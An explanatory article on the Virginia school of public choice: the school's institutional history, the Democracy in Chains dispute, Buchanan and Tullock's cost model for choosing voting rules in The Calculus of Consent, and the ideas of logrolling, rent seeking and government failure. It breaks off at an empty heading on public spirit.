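# The Virginia School of Public Choice: Buchanan, Tullock and "The Calculus of Consent"

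## How the Virginia school began and what it set out to explain

The Virginia school is a tradition in political economy that studies politics with the tools economists use for markets. It is named after the state where its members taught, at three universities in turn. Its founding text is *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by the economist James Buchanan (1919–2013) and Gordon Tullock (1922–2014), a lawyer by training. The book helped start the wider field of public choice, which uses economic methods to study voters, politicians and officials.

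In the years after the Second World War, economists had a developed theory of how markets fail but no comparable theory of government, and Buchanan began from this gap. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Steven Teles wrote in a 2017 essay for Boston Review that the standard textbooks pointed out market failures and treated them as problems government could readily fix. For example, a factory that pays nothing for its smoke will make too much of it. Economists usually worked out the ideal tax on the smoke without asking whether legislators with elections to win would pass it. Peter Boettke, an economist of the school, recounts on Econlib that Buchanan argued in his first major publication that economists need a theory of the state before they can say how to pay for what government does.

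Buchanan based his own theory on methodological individualism, the rule of explaining collective outcomes by the choices of individuals rather than the will of a group or state. When a block of flats "decides" to repaint its stairwell, the explanation lies in what each owner wanted and how the owners count votes. He also saw politics as a form of exchange, in which people accept government because each can gain from shared arrangements, as in a trade. Neighbours on a dark private lane will split the price of a lamp that none of them would buy alone, if each values the light at more than their share of the bill.

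Buchanan's standard of success was the Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. If two nurses swap shifts because each prefers the other's hours, and the ward runs as well as before, the swap is a Pareto improvement. It is much harder for an outsider to tell whether a law or a tax is one. According to Fleury and Marciano (2018), in *The Making of a Constitutionalist*, Buchanan had concluded by 1959 that economists cannot know in advance which policy is a Pareto improvement. In his view, they can only offer a proposal as a hypothesis and test it by seeing whether everyone concerned agrees to it. This gives a special place to the unanimity rule, under which a proposal passes only if every member agrees.

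### Wicksell's proposal and the trouble with majorities

The link between consent and efficiency came from the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell (1851–1926). Buchanan found Wicksell's 1896 work on just taxation while browsing in Chicago in the idle weeks after finishing his doctorate. In his Nobel lecture, *The Constitution of Economic Policy* (1986), he recalled "a tremendous surge of self-confidence" at finding that an established figure had already challenged the orthodoxy he disliked. He began translating the work at once.

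To see Wicksell's argument, suppose a village of 100 people considers a harbour that costs 10,000 crowns, or 100 crowns each. It is worth 150 crowns to each of the 51 villagers who ship goods, and nothing to the other 49. The 51 vote for it and win, although the harbour is worth only 7,650 crowns in all. Suppose instead that it is worth 250 crowns to each of the 51, or 12,750 in total. The shippers could then pay the whole bill, about 196 crowns each, and still gain, and the others would have no reason to object. In general, if spending is worth more than it costs, some division of the bill leaves nobody worse off. Wicksell therefore wanted parliaments to vote on each item of spending together with the tax to pay for it, and to require close to unanimous approval. He stopped short of full unanimity because a single member could then hold out for a private reward. He also granted that a tax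 can be just only if the distribution of property is just to begin with.

Majority voting can also produce cycles, which the economists Duncan Black and Kenneth Arrow analysed around 1950. If three voters rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so no option wins for good. Most economists considered these cycles a flaw. Buchanan argued in 1954 that they protect minorities, because a majority whose membership keeps changing cannot go on exploiting the same people.

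He still did not admire majority rule. Fleury and Marciano note that in the same year he ranked the market above voting on grounds of freedom, because every voter risks being in a dissenting minority.

### From Charlottesville to Fairfax

Buchanan dated the school to a conversation in early 1948 with Warren Nutter, a fellow graduate student at the University of Chicago. Both thought that economics was neglecting its roots in moral philosophy in favor of technique. By 1957 both men were on the faculty of the University of Virginia in Charlottesville, where they founded the Thomas Jefferson Center for Studies in Political Economy and Social Philosophy. Some histories date the Center from 1958, when Buchanan described its aims in a university newsletter. He wrote that it was for scholars who wished to preserve "a social order based on individual liberty". The aim was openly normative from the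 start, although Buchanan held that the economic analysis itself could stay neutral. A five-year grant from the William Volker Fund let the founders invite and hire whom they liked. Ronald Coase, who later won a Nobel Prize, and the monetary economist Leland Yeager joined them.

Tullock arrived in 1958 on a postdoctoral fellowship, after practising law in Chicago and spending nine years in the United States Foreign Service, partly in China. Grandjean, in the working paper *Gordon Tullock on Majority Voting*, uses Tullock's letters and drafts to show how much of the later book originated with him. Tullock had read Anthony Downs, who applied economic reasoning to party competition but accepted majority rule without question. In a 1959 article, Tullock challenged majority rule by examining how majorities vote themselves benefits at the general expense. The same year he circulated a paper on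 constitutions that weighed the harm people suffer from decisions made without their consent against the time and effort of bargaining for it. That paper became the sixth chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, which contains the core of the book's model of voting rules. Buchanan contributed the framework he drew from Wicksell, which combined public finance, a contract among citizens, and unanimity as the benchmark. He was already arguing for the unanimity benchmark in his comments on Tullock's drafts.

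*The Calculus of Consent* found readers outside economics, and Buchanan and Tullock used that interest to organise a group. In an essay on the Public Choice Society's *About PCS* page, Buchanan recalls a small conference in Charlottesville in April 1963 that brought together economists, political scientists and sociologists. The conference led to a Committee on Non-Market Decision-Making and a journal that Tullock edited. Nobody liked the names, and in 1967 the group renamed itself the Public Choice Society and the journal became *Public Choice*.

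By then the Center was in trouble at the University of Virginia. In 1961 the Ford Foundation turned down its application for more than a million dollars, citing a lack of methodological and political balance. Two years later a university committee reached a similar conclusion. *Neoliberalism, the Virginia School, and the Geldard Report* (Levy and Peart 2019) records that the committee's members called the economists "neo-liberal" and thought their graduate teaching out of date. The administration declined to promote Tullock and made no serious effort to keep Coase, who left for Chicago. Tullock went to Rice University in 1967 and Buchanan to the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1968. Nutter took up policy work in Washington, and of the original core only Yeager stayed.

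Members of the school have written much of this history, which shows in how they judge the university's motives. Boettke, Clark and Kroencke (2022), in *Academic Entrepreneurship in Sometimes Hostile Environments*, conclude that the administrators chose "conformity to a comfortable ideology at the expense of academic achievement". Fleury and Marciano, who work at French universities, confirm that the dean wanted to change the department's political orientation. But they give more weight than the insiders do to the Center's defence of school vouchers at a time when "freedom of choice" in Virginia also meant keeping schools segregated in practice. This makes it understandable that more progressive colleagues placed the Center on the far right. The pressure is documented, but whether it came from intolerance or from a fair worry about a one-sided department is a matter of judgement. People with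 a stake in the answer have made that judgement most often.

Virginia Polytechnic Institute, now called Virginia Tech, hired Tullock in 1968. Buchanan followed in 1969, after a single year in Los Angeles, which student unrest had spoiled for him, and became director of the Center for Study of Public Choice. This time the quarrel was over method. After Daniel Orr arrived as department chairman in 1978, the department moved towards more mathematical work, which Buchanan thought lost sight of the purpose of economics. In 1983 the Center moved to George Mason University in Fairfax, a young institution near Washington that could hire seven of its economists at once. It is still there. The Center's *About the Center* page traces the label "Virginia School of Political Economy" to the Center's time at three Virginia universities.

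### The 1986 Nobel Prize

In October 1986 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave the economics prize to Buchanan alone, without Tullock. The official record, *Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences in Memory of Alfred Nobel 1986*, credits him with developing "the contractual and constitutional bases for the theory of economic and political decision-making".

In the *Award ceremony speech*, Ståhl explained the Academy's reasons for the award. Public choice scholars had applied ordinary economic theory to parties, agencies and interest groups, reasoning that people do not become "economic eunuchs" when they enter politics. They had shown that attempts to correct market failures can produce "policy failures" as serious as the original problem. Buchanan, starting from Wicksell, had extended the idea of voluntary exchange between two people to a social contract from which nobody loses.

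Reporters were mostly interested in the politics. The Los Angeles Times' *Economic Theorist of 'Public Choice' School* (1986) called the school "generally conservative" and named its adherents in the Reagan administration, among them the budget director, James Miller. It quoted the economist Arjo Klamer, who called Buchanan an "intellectual giant" but complained of "economic imperialism", the belief that economic reasoning applies to everything. In *Notes on Nobelity*, Buchanan (2001) remembered journalists who mocked the Nobel award because any fool knows that politicians look after themselves. He partly blamed himself for talking about the budget deficit too soon. He also wrote that no single contribution of his explained the prize, and that the committee had honoured a research programme with many participants.

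### The dispute over *Democracy in Chains*

The sharpest attack on the school came in 2017, four years after Buchanan's death, in *Democracy in Chains* by the Duke University historian Nancy MacLean. She argued that Buchanan built public choice because he resented *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court ruling against segregated public schools. She said he wanted to restrain democratic majorities for the benefit of the wealthy, and later supplied methods for doing so to Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship in Chile and to the American businessman Charles Koch.

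Her case is strongest on Virginia's schools. The state's leaders had answered *Brown* with a policy of "massive resistance". In September 1958 the governor closed nine schools, shutting out nearly 13,000 white pupils to keep out fewer than fifty Black ones. Courts struck down the closures in January 1959. In *James M. Buchanan, Segregation, and Virginia's Massive Resistance* (2020), published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, the historian James Hershman reconstructs what followed. On 10 February Buchanan and Nutter issued a report arguing that publicly funded private schools would cost less than state-run ones and give parents more choice. Every member of the commission then drafting a new school policy received a copy. On 9 April allies of massive resistance proposed to remove the guarantee of public schools from the state constitution. Three days later Buchanan and Nutter began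 publishing a shorter version of their report in a Richmond newspaper. The House of Delegates rejected the proposal on 20 April, by 53 votes to 45.

The report, the articles and their dates are matters of record. That the two economists wrote the April articles in order to help the amendment is Hershman's inference from the timing. It is a reasonable one, since the amendment's opponents relied heavily on the economic harm it would do. (He had earlier tied the articles to the February campaign, because he knew them only from undated clippings.)

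The two men's motives are harder to establish. In the February report they disapproved of both "involuntary (or coercive) segregation and involuntary integration", then set the racial question aside. Fleury and Marciano document the two men's ties to James Kilpatrick, a segregationist newspaper editor, but find no evidence that the pair shared his views. Hershman considers Buchanan's racial opinions hard to determine and adds that the survival of segregation "did not seem to trouble him". Farrell and Teles, who do not share Buchanan's politics, say that even someone politically naive would have understood what privatising schools meant in Virginia in 1959. They suggest that Buchanan cared about liberty as he understood it and was ready to use white Southern politics to advance it.

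The larger claim, that public choice itself grew out of hostility to *Brown*, rests on weak inference. MacLean reads the phrase "individual liberty" in Buchanan's request for funds for the Center as code for the Southern racial order, but Farrell and Teles found nothing in the documents she cites to support this reading. The dates also weaken the claim, because Buchanan discovered Wicksell in 1948 and was writing about taxation by unanimous consent in 1949, five years before the ruling. *James M. Buchanan and the Political Economy of Desegregation* (Magness, Carden and Geloso, 2019) reports that neither the archives nor his published work supports her account of the school's origins. Two of the three had been among the book's libertarian critics from the beginning, but *The Sound of Silence* (Fleury and Marciano, 2018), a long review in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, also found "dubious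 conjectures" and too much emphasis on one man. Still, the theory is not entirely separate from the school crisis. In their other article, Fleury and Marciano treat the voucher paper as an early application of Buchanan's constitutional ideas, at a time when he regarded changes in the rules made without general consent as a threat to freedom.

MacLean's claims about Chile and Koch have even less support in the documents. Buchanan lectured to members of the Chilean elite and recommended balancing budgets and requiring large majorities to approve spending, but Farrell and Teles point out that MacLean cites no source showing that he shaped the 1980 constitution or its electoral system. She reads a 1997 speech by Koch as adopting Buchanan's strategy, but in it Koch was promoting his own management philosophy and mentioned Buchanan twice in passing. Farrell and Teles accept that papers still closed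 to researchers might prove her right.

MacLean has had defenders. Marshall Steinbaum, also in Boston Review, accepted that Buchanan's institutes were near the centre of academic support for white supremacy in Virginia. An intellectual historian writing in Public Seminar's *The Controversy over Democracy in Chains* (2017) complained that the critics, most of them libertarians, had not engaged with her core arguments. Scholars also still disagree about vouchers, and in particular about what Buchanan and Nutter's 1965 revision of their report means. Levy and Peart (2024), in *Response to Kuehn*, see in it a new concern with how voting rules treat minorities. Kuehn (2024), in *Nutter and Buchanan Did Not Turn Against Tuition Grants for Segregated Schools*, disputes earlier claims of a change of heart, arguing that the revised text contains no call to cut off segregated academies and no word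 of disapproval. They could both be right, since an interest in fair representation is compatible with leaving the grants in place.

Another charge is that the theory is undemocratic, whatever its origins. The political scientist Michael Chwe argued that Buchanan wanted to give every citizen a veto over new laws. Georg Vanberg answered in The Monkey Cage's *Was Nobel Laureate James Buchanan really opposed to democracy?* (2017) that this confuses two levels of decision. Buchanan asked for unanimity in constitutional choice, when people choose the rules for later political decisions. He did not ask for it in ordinary politics, when people make decisions within existing rules, and he expected citizens to reject it there as unworkable. *The Calculus of Consent* supports Vanberg on this point. But Vanberg grants that Buchanan probably favoured tighter limits on majorities than many other people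 would, and that he was not a democrat if democracy means unrestrained majority rule.

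## How to choose a voting rule: the argument of "The Calculus of Consent"

The distinction between choosing rules and deciding under them comes from a model of voting in chapters 6 to 8 of *The Calculus of Consent*. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a self-interested person who must decide, before any particular issue comes up, how many members of a group have to agree before the group can act. The number can range from any one member to all of them. The person expects two kinds of cost from each rule and looks for the rule with the smallest total.

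### Two costs that move in opposite directions

External cost is the loss a person expects from decisions that others make without that person's consent. The book's sixth chapter, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, starts from the extreme case in which any single member of a group can order action on everyone's behalf. Suppose a town pays for road repairs out of property tax and any resident can have a street repaired on request. Each resident gets the full benefit of the repair but pays a small share of the bill, so the town repairs far too many streets. As the number of residents who must agree rises, fewer repairs are approved and the expected loss falls. It reaches zero under the unanimity rule, because nobody accepts a loss that they can block.

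Economists already used the idea of an external cost for private harms, such as factory smoke that soils a neighbour's laundry. Buchanan and Tullock extended it to government. A tax that someone pays unwillingly for services to people in another district imposes an external cost on that person, just as the smoke does on the neighbour.

As with Wicksell's harbour, everyone may agree to a project if the bill is divided suitably. The seventh chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, gives the example of factory smoke that does householders more damage than a filter would cost. The householders can agree to tax themselves to pay the factory to install one, and both sides gain. The victims pay the polluter here because the factory starts out free to emit smoke.

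Decision-making cost is the time, effort and bargaining a person expects to spend on reaching agreement. It rises slowly at first and then steeply as the number of people who must agree increases. Someone who needs 51 votes out of 100 can turn to another member if one asks too much, but when all 100 must agree, no voter can be replaced, so each can demand the whole gain in exchange for consent. Buchanan and Tullock thought that in large groups this cost might approach infinity near unanimity, if it includes the value of good bargains that people fail to reach.

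Buchanan and Tullock give the practical example of a zoning rule in some American towns that lets the owners of a fifth of the nearby property block a change in how a plot is used, so the change needs the consent of the owners of 80 per cent. They argue that this is much easier to get than unanimous consent, because a stubborn owner will hesitate to refuse an offer of compensation for fear of not finding enough allies to make up the blocking fifth.

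As an invented example of how the two costs combine, suppose the external cost is 100(1 − k)² and the decision-making cost is 50k², where k is the share of the group that must agree.

| Share who must agree | External cost | Decision-making cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 25.0 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| Two thirds | 11.1 | 22.2 | 33.3 |
| Four fifths | 4.0 | 32.0 | 36.0 |
| Everyone | 0.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

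The total is lowest where a slightly stricter rule reduces external cost by exactly as much as it raises decision-making cost. Here, 200(1 − k) = 100k, so k = 2/3. Buchanan and Tullock expected decision-making cost to rise sharply near unanimity, which would make the total cost of the strictest rules higher than the table shows.

### Why different activities call for different rules

If a bad decision would do four times as much damage, 400 replaces 100 in the formula and the best share rises to 8/9. Buchanan and Tullock had such cases in mind when they wrote about changes to property rights, where a person may fear confiscation and will accept a great deal of bargaining for protection. They expected people to accept a less demanding rule for schooling, fire safety or mosquito control.

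The voting rule also affects whether the group should act at all. In the first version of the example, if leaving the activity in private hands costs the person 40, collective action is worthwhile only if k lies between about 0.46 and 0.88. Below that range, the person fears the group's decisions more than the private harm, and above it, the bargaining costs more than it is worth. In the version with 400, the lowest possible total cost is 44.4, so the person would leave the activity private whatever the rule. Buchanan and Tullock complained that scholars had long assessed state action as if everyone consented to it, when much of it makes sense only under some voting rules.

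Nothing in this argument makes one half a special threshold. Buchanan and Tullock argued that singling out simple majority would require showing that one of the cost curves bends sharply at the midpoint. The economist Dennis Mueller later proposed such a bend. If 40 votes out of 100 are enough, 43 people can pass a measure and 45 others can then repeal it, so decision-making costs jump once the threshold drops to half or below. Dougherty, Edward and Ragan (2013), in *The Value of Formalism*, point out that this does not always happen. Four of the nine justices of the US Supreme Court can agree to hear a case, and the other five cannot undo it. Even where Mueller's point holds, it is only a reason to avoid rules that require less than a majority, not stricter ones.

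The size and make-up of the group matter too. For a majority, 501 people must agree in a group of 1,000 but only 51 in a group of 100, although a bad decision may hurt each citizen just as much in either group. Buchanan and Tullock concluded that governments should act through the smallest unit that covers most of the people affected. In a deeply divided community, decision-making costs and external costs are both high, because people bargain harder and have more to fear from one another. They therefore thought many activities that suited collective control in Sweden should stay private in India, Switzerland or the United States.

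### Agreeing on rules before knowing who will win

So far the model describes one person's choice. A constitution requires many people to settle on the same rule, and they would seem to need a second rule for choosing it, a third for choosing the second, and so on. Buchanan and Tullock stop the regress by assuming unanimity at the constitutional stage.

Buchanan and Tullock thought unanimous agreement on a constitution plausible because people choosing long-lasting rules do not know which side they will be on later. Card players who discuss the rules before the deal have little reason to want rules that favour a particular hand. Similarly, citizens who expect to be sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority will want rules that work well for someone in either position. To do better by rigging the rules, they would have to foresee the issues and the votes, gain more from the rigged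 rule on some issues than they would lose on the rest, and still persuade everyone to adopt it. Citizens need not be generous to reason this way, so a selfish person and an altruist might choose the same constitution.

Citizens can therefore agree unanimously to a rule that will sometimes override them. All the residents of a town might agree to decide road repairs by majority rule, and the town might later repair a road over the objections of 40 of them. That repair is not a Pareto improvement, because the 40 lose from it. Buchanan and Tullock accept this, reasoning that each resident expected to lose less from such decisions than from endless bargaining.

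The philosopher John Rawls later used a similar device, in which people choose principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance" about who they are. Munger and Vanberg (2021), in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, note that people in Buchanan's version face much less uncertainty. Buchanan believed that real people come close to this uncertainty whenever they expect a rule to last a long time.

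Buchanan and Tullock also limited their argument to societies whose members approach the constitution as equals, in the sense that no visible difference among them would predictably sort them into permanent coalitions. A dominant group already in power would have no economic reason to give others an equal part in government. They wrote that the analysis therefore has "little relevance" for a society sharply divided by class, race, religion or ethnicity in which one coalition holds a clear advantage when people choose the rules. They cautioned against making too much of this limit, because some movement between groups is enough to keep coalitions temporary. The condition is still demanding, and Virginia in 1962 would have struggled to meet it, given the racial division that had just shaped its school laws.

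### The case for majority rule

In *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, the political scientist Douglas Rae (1969) instead asked which rule would least often leave a person on the losing side. A voter loses when the group does something the voter opposes or fails to do something the voter supports. Rae's answer was majority rule. In *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, Taylor (1969) proved that no other threshold does as well, provided members vote independently and nobody knows their future preferences.

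If five voters are each equally likely to vote yes or no, a yes voter loses under majority rule when at most one of the other four agrees, which happens 5 times in 16. A no voter loses equally often, so the overall chance of losing is 31 per cent. Under unanimity, a no voter never loses, but a yes voter loses whenever any of the other four disagrees, which happens 15 times in 16. The overall chance of losing is therefore 47 per cent.

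The result depends on counting unwanted action and blocked action as equally bad. Rae set aside differences of intensity as too hard to handle in theory, and observed that a conservative would probably give more weight to unwanted change. With five voters, requiring four votes is better than requiring three if an unwanted action counts more than one and a half times as much as a blocked one. Unanimity is best if an unwanted action counts more than four times as much. Rae and the Virginia economists were closer than they first appear. He noted that they had also suggested that simple majority would tend to minimize costs in circumstances much like those he assumed.

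A deeper difference between them is whether voters can compensate the losers. Rae's voters can only accept or reject a fixed proposal, so his theorem fits a referendum better than a negotiation. In *The Calculus of Consent*, people can rewrite a proposal and pay the losers until everyone agrees, so a good project fails only when bargaining is too costly. The book counts that failure as part of decision-making cost.

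Differences in how strongly voters care do not always weaken the case for majority rule, however. In *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, Schmitz and Tröger (2010) allowed for voters who are unsure how strongly they will care. Majority rule still gave the highest expected benefit in many settings, though other rules could do better when voters' preferences were correlated. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* considers large elections in which voting is voluntary and takes some effort, so that people who care more are more likely to vote. It shows that majority rule then maximises total welfare and that no supermajority rule does. A two-thirds requirement, for example, gives the preferences of the side it protects four times the weight of the other side's.

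### What later models did to the curves

Buchanan and Tullock drew their curves from general reasoning. When later researchers derived the curves from explicit assumptions about voters, the shapes often changed. Dougherty and Edward (2004), in *The Pareto Efficiency and Expected Costs of k-Majority Rules*, found that external costs can be negligible across a range of supermajority rules. In a large group with mixed views, a measure that harms many people is almost as certain to fail at a threshold of 80 per cent as at 100, so requiring unanimity adds little protection.

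In a 2015 article, Dougherty and colleagues simulated 100 voters in three groups that tended to lose, break even or gain from a proposal. In a single vote, external costs fell steeply as the number of votes required rose from about 45 to 55, and stayed near zero above that. They then let the voters consider successive versions of a proposal until one passed. Each version was better for everyone than the last, but each round had a cost in time. The best threshold for a typical voter was 95 votes when the proposals improved quickly and 82 when they improved slowly. When each round cost ten times as much, the best thresholds were much lower.

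Other simulations departed further from the book. In one, each new proposal made half of the voters worse off and the rest better off. Raising the threshold from 40 to 50 then increased external costs, because a later, more harmful measure passed. Any threshold up to 37 was better. People could also disagree about the rule. In the simulations with steadily improving proposals, members of the group that gained from the start would have been content with any threshold up to 60. This supports the condition that people must not know their future position when they choose a rule. The simulated voters never bargained or held out for better terms, so the results are more informative about external costs than about the steep rise in decision-making costs near unanimity.

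Nguyen (2024), in *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority*, showed that there may be no best rule in the middle. In the invented example, each cost rises at an increasing rate as k moves towards the end where that cost is high, which guarantees a single lowest point for the total. If both curves bend the other way, the lowest total lies at one end, so the person should want either unanimity or no collective action. For instance, if the external cost is 100(1 − k²) and the decision-making cost is 60√k, the total is 100 with no collective action, about 117 at one half, and 60 at unanimity. With other shapes, several rules can tie for the lowest total.

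Buchanan and Tullock's own account of property rights already has one curve of this kind, since the external cost stays high until almost everyone must agree. The other curve is harder to accept. Nguyen suggests that the last voters may be easier to persuade because so many have already agreed. That could happen when people are forming an opinion, but when they are dividing a gain, the last voter has the most reason to hold out.

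### The status quo and the consent nobody gave

The political philosopher Brian Barry objected in *Political Argument* (1965) that unanimity favours the status quo. Munger and Vanberg, who defend Buchanan, illustrate the problem with five voters and a two-thirds rule. If three voters want a change and two oppose it, the existing arrangement survives. It also survives if everyone's preferences are reversed, so that only two want the change. The rule therefore treats the two options unequally, giving more power to voters who prefer the status quo.

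Rae went further in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (1975), arguing that government by everyone's consent is logically impossible because doing nothing is also a policy. If two neighbours disagree about whether lorries may use their road, one of them will have to live with an outcome they did not accept, whatever the voting rule. Under a unanimity rule, the person who wants a change loses. In Rae's example, the rule entitles someone to keep a twenty-seventh fur coat rather than feed another person's sick child.

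Compensation is only a partial answer, because what a group can offer opponents of reform depends on what it already owns. The child's parents may have nothing that the owner of the coats wants. Munger and Vanberg reply that critics need some standard, independent of agreement, for deciding which changes are legitimate. Buchanan refused to supply one because he thought economists had no business imposing their own values on others. That is a good reason for economists to be modest, but it does not show that people who gain from an unjust arrangement deserve a veto over ending it.

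A stronger reply separates the choice of a constitution from ordinary politics, where a majority could tax the owner of the coats if the constitution allowed it. But if constitutional change requires unanimity, people who benefit from the existing constitution could block its reform. Viktor Vanberg (2013) answers that members of any lasting association would accept constitutional amendments without unanimity, as they do ordinary decisions, because unanimous agreement takes too much time and effort to reach. Each member would keep the right to leave. This makes the status quo much less secure, but it also makes consent look weak, since most citizens are born into their state and, as Vanberg grants, the right to leave is worth only as much as the alternatives available to them.

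No actual population has agreed to its constitution as the model describes. According to an essay on Econlib, this does not matter, because the contract is only a way of expressing the idea that basic rules should be acceptable to everyone. Leland Yeager, Buchanan's old colleague in Charlottesville, was less patient with this sort of language and, according to the online forum Liberty Matters (2013), loved to say that "conceptual unanimity" meant "NOT unanimity". The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard made a similar complaint, repeated in the Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy*, that when 80 per cent counts as near enough to everyone, the remaining fifth have not consented.

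How much this weakens the theory depends on the purpose of consent in it. Geoffrey Brennan, who wrote several works with Buchanan, argues in *Politics-as-exchange and The Calculus of Consent* (2012) that Buchanan and Tullock's book never used consent to show that citizens have a duty to obey. In his view, its purpose is to identify rules from which everyone can expect to gain, and a hypothetical agreement can do that. But Brennan also sees a problem with simply adding decision-making costs to external costs, because people take on the former voluntarily, whereas others impose the latter on them. Adding the two makes sense if only the overall gain matters. If coercion is also bad in itself, external costs should count for more, and the best rule lies closer to unanimity than the sum of the two curves suggests.

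## Politics without romance: vote trading, rent seeking and government failure

Chapter 10 of *The Calculus of Consent*, "Simple Majority Voting," explains how the external costs in the book's model arise under majority rule. It grew out of Tullock's 1959 article and describes a township of 100 farmers who depend on local roads to reach the state highways. Any farmer can propose a repair, and if a majority approves, all the farmers pay for it through the property tax.

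### Trading votes for roads

Suppose there are 20 roads with five farmers on each, and repairing a road costs $1,000, or $10 for each of the 100 farmers. The repair is worth $120 to each farmer on that road, or $600 in all, which is $400 less than it costs. If the farmers voted on each road separately, the 95 who do not use that road would vote no.

Logrolling, or trading votes so that each side supports a measure the other wants, changes the result. The farmers on 11 roads have 55 votes and can agree to support one another's repairs. Each of them then pays $110 in tax, gets a repair worth $120, and gains $10. The other 45 farmers each pay $110 and get nothing, and the township as a whole loses $4,400.

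Such a coalition is unstable, because the 45 losers need to win over only two of its roads to form a majority of their own. Buchanan and Tullock expected overlapping bargains instead. If the roads form a circle and the farmers on each road trade votes with those on the five roads on each side, every repair passes by 55 votes to 45. Each farmer comes out $10 ahead on the 11 repairs they voted for but pays another $90 for the nine they voted against, so everyone ends up $80 worse off.

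If the others find new partners, farmers who refuse to trade each pay $190 for 19 repairs and get none of their own. Buchanan and Tullock thought it unlikely that farmers would foresee these losses and hold back, because whoever trades first gains for a while, and restraint works only if everyone trusts everyone else. The farmers might still agree to change the voting rule. If a repair needed 61 votes, a bargain would have to include 13 roads, and its members would each pay $130 for a repair worth $120. That would stop the wasteful trades, but it would also make useful repairs harder to agree on.

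Vote trading can also do good. Suppose a repair is now worth $300 to each of the five farmers, or $1,500 in all, which is more than it costs. A separate vote still fails by 95 to 5, since the other farmers would each pay $10 for a road they never use. If trading gets all 20 roads repaired, each farmer pays $200 and gains $300. Trading lets people give up what matters less to them for what matters more, while a single vote gives a passionate supporter and a nearly indifferent opponent equal weight. Trading can also protect minorities. Buchanan and Tullock imagined a proposal to deny Southern Democrats free radio time. It might pass in a national referendum, but Congress would never enact it, because the minority's supporters would offer their votes on other bills to stop it.

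The waste therefore comes from trading votes under a rule that lets the winners leave almost half the cost to people outside the bargain. It requires only that a measure's benefits be more concentrated than its costs. The trades don't have to be explicit, since a party can build a majority from groups that each care about one item in its programme and tolerate the rest. Buchanan and Tullock expected the same process to produce high general taxes with many special exemptions.

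### Spending money to win favours

The farmers get roads for their money, but people also spend resources to obtain privileges such as monopolies and tariffs. Tullock analysed this spending in a 1967 paper, and Anne Krueger named it rent seeking in 1974. A rent here is income above what a resource would earn in open competition, such as the extra profit of a firm whose rivals the law keeps out. Economists had usually treated that profit as a transfer from customers to the firm, and counted as waste only the sales that the high price prevented. Tullock pointed out that firms will also pay lawyers and lobbyists to win the privilege, and that this work produces nothing of value. A bakery that buys a better oven is also seeking profit, but its customers get better bread. Buchanan (2003) explains in *Politics Without Romance* that only one group can win the privilege, so whatever the others spent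 is lost.

In 1980 Tullock modelled rent seeking as a kind of lottery. Each of n equal rivals for a prize worth V buys as many tickets as they like. A rival who spends x while the others spend Y in total has a chance x/(x + Y) of winning, and so expects to gain

Vx/(x + Y) − x.

Spending more is worthwhile until the last dollar adds one dollar to the expected prize, which happens when VY/(x + Y)² = 1. Because the rivals are alike, they all spend the same amount, so Y = (n − 1)x. Substituting this gives spending of x = V(n − 1)/n² for each rival and V(n − 1)/n in total.

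Two rivals for a licence worth $1 million therefore spend $250,000 each, or half its value in total. Ten rivals spend only $90,000 each, but together they spend 90 per cent of its value.

Recorded lobbying spending is often a far smaller share of the value of the favours at stake than this. Economists call this the Tullock puzzle. Money may have only a weak effect on the outcome. If each rival's chance of winning depends on spending raised to a small power r, total spending by n rivals for a prize worth V falls to rV(n − 1)/n, so with r = 0.1 two rivals spend only 5 per cent of the prize. Many favours also face no organised opposition, and with a single contestant the formula gives zero. A tariff can be worth millions to a few producers but cost each consumer too little to justify a campaign against it. Even the producers may leave the lobbying to one another, since all of them benefit whoever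 pays.

These explanations make the formula a poor guide to what any particular industry will spend. But a lot can be wasted even when spending is low. When all 20 roads are repaired, the farmers lose a total of $8,000, even though they hire no lobbyists.

### Failure compared with what?

Government failure occurs when political action wastes resources or does worse than an available alternative. Buchanan objected to judging real markets against an ideal government, and judging real governments against an ideal market would be the same mistake. In the foreword to Buchanan's *Politics as Public Choice* (2000), the economist Robert Tollison says the relevant choice is between imperfect markets and imperfect governments. He adds that there is no automatic presumption for or against government intervention, so each case needs its own comparison.

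Suppose a factory's smoke costs the people of a town $100,000 a year. An ideal tax would cut the total cost, including the expense of cleaner equipment, to $40,000. The legislature instead passes a tax full of exemptions that cuts it only to $80,000. The town is still better off than with no tax. If a tax without exemptions could have passed, the exemptions are a government failure, but the remedy is a better tax. Leaving the factory alone would be better only if the actual tax pushed the total above $100,000. Neither the size of the smoke problem nor the fact that legislators make mistakes shows whether a tax will turn out better or worse than no tax.

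Government failure is different from corruption, in which officials break the rules for private gain. The farmers break no rules when they vote. A policy is also not a government failure just because someone dislikes it. A taxpayer may oppose a pension that moves money from rich to poor, but the pension is not a failure if it reaches its intended recipients as cheaply as any available alternative would. Regulatory capture, the steering of regulation toward the regulated industry's interests, is one of several forms of government failure.

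### Behavioral symmetry

Buchanan gave a lecture titled "Politics without Romance" in Vienna in 1978, and later used the phrase to summarize public choice. The romance was the belief that a government knows what is good for its citizens and wants only to provide it. He replaced this belief with behavioral symmetry, the rule that analysts assume people have the same mix of motives in politics as in markets.

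Brennan and Buchanan defended this rule in "Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis", the fourth chapter of *The Reason of Rules* (1985). They argued that a comparison of markets and government, like an experiment, should change only one thing at a time. Someone who assumes selfish shopkeepers and selfless officials, and then finds that officials do better, has learned nothing about government, because the assumption guaranteed the result. Symmetry also allows an analyst to assume that people are generous, provided they are equally generous in shops and in parliaments.

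### Public spirit and the evidence

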